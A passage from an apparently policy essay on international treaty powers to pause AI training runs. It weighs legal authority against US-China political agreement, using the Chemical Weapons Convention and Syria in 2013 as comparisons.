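The opposite failure, in which the powers are never used, is at least as likely. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An annual exercise, with a real order to pause a small training run for a few hours, would help keep the procedure usable and test the domestic laws needed to enforce it.

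### Does political agreement matter more than law?

The United States and China can stop a training run with a phone call if they agree to, but if they disagree, a treaty order may be worthless because nobody can force either of them to comply. In Syria in 2013, the fast timetable depended on a deal between Russia and the United States. On this view, diplomats should spend their time on trust and communication. Brookings criticises attempts to treat the US-Chinese dialogue on AI like an arms control negotiation, and describes an analyst's alternative, a "crisis management mechanism" based on agreed red lines. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports a light framework of shared risk definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses.

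This is largely right about the two great powers, and a crisis channel between them would be useful even without a treaty. But a political deal needs domestic law to bind a company, and a company may go to court if an official stops its training run without clear authority. The other 58 states in the example also need some way to take part. Even the Syrian deal was quick partly because a treaty was already in place.

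Legal authority also determines what happens while governments argue. In the example, the host state and its rival might need 40 days to agree on what the tests mean. If the treaty allows only recommendations, training continues during the talks and the model is finished by day 45. If the council has confirmed a temporary order, training stays paused from day 6, which gives the host state a reason to reach agreement quickly.
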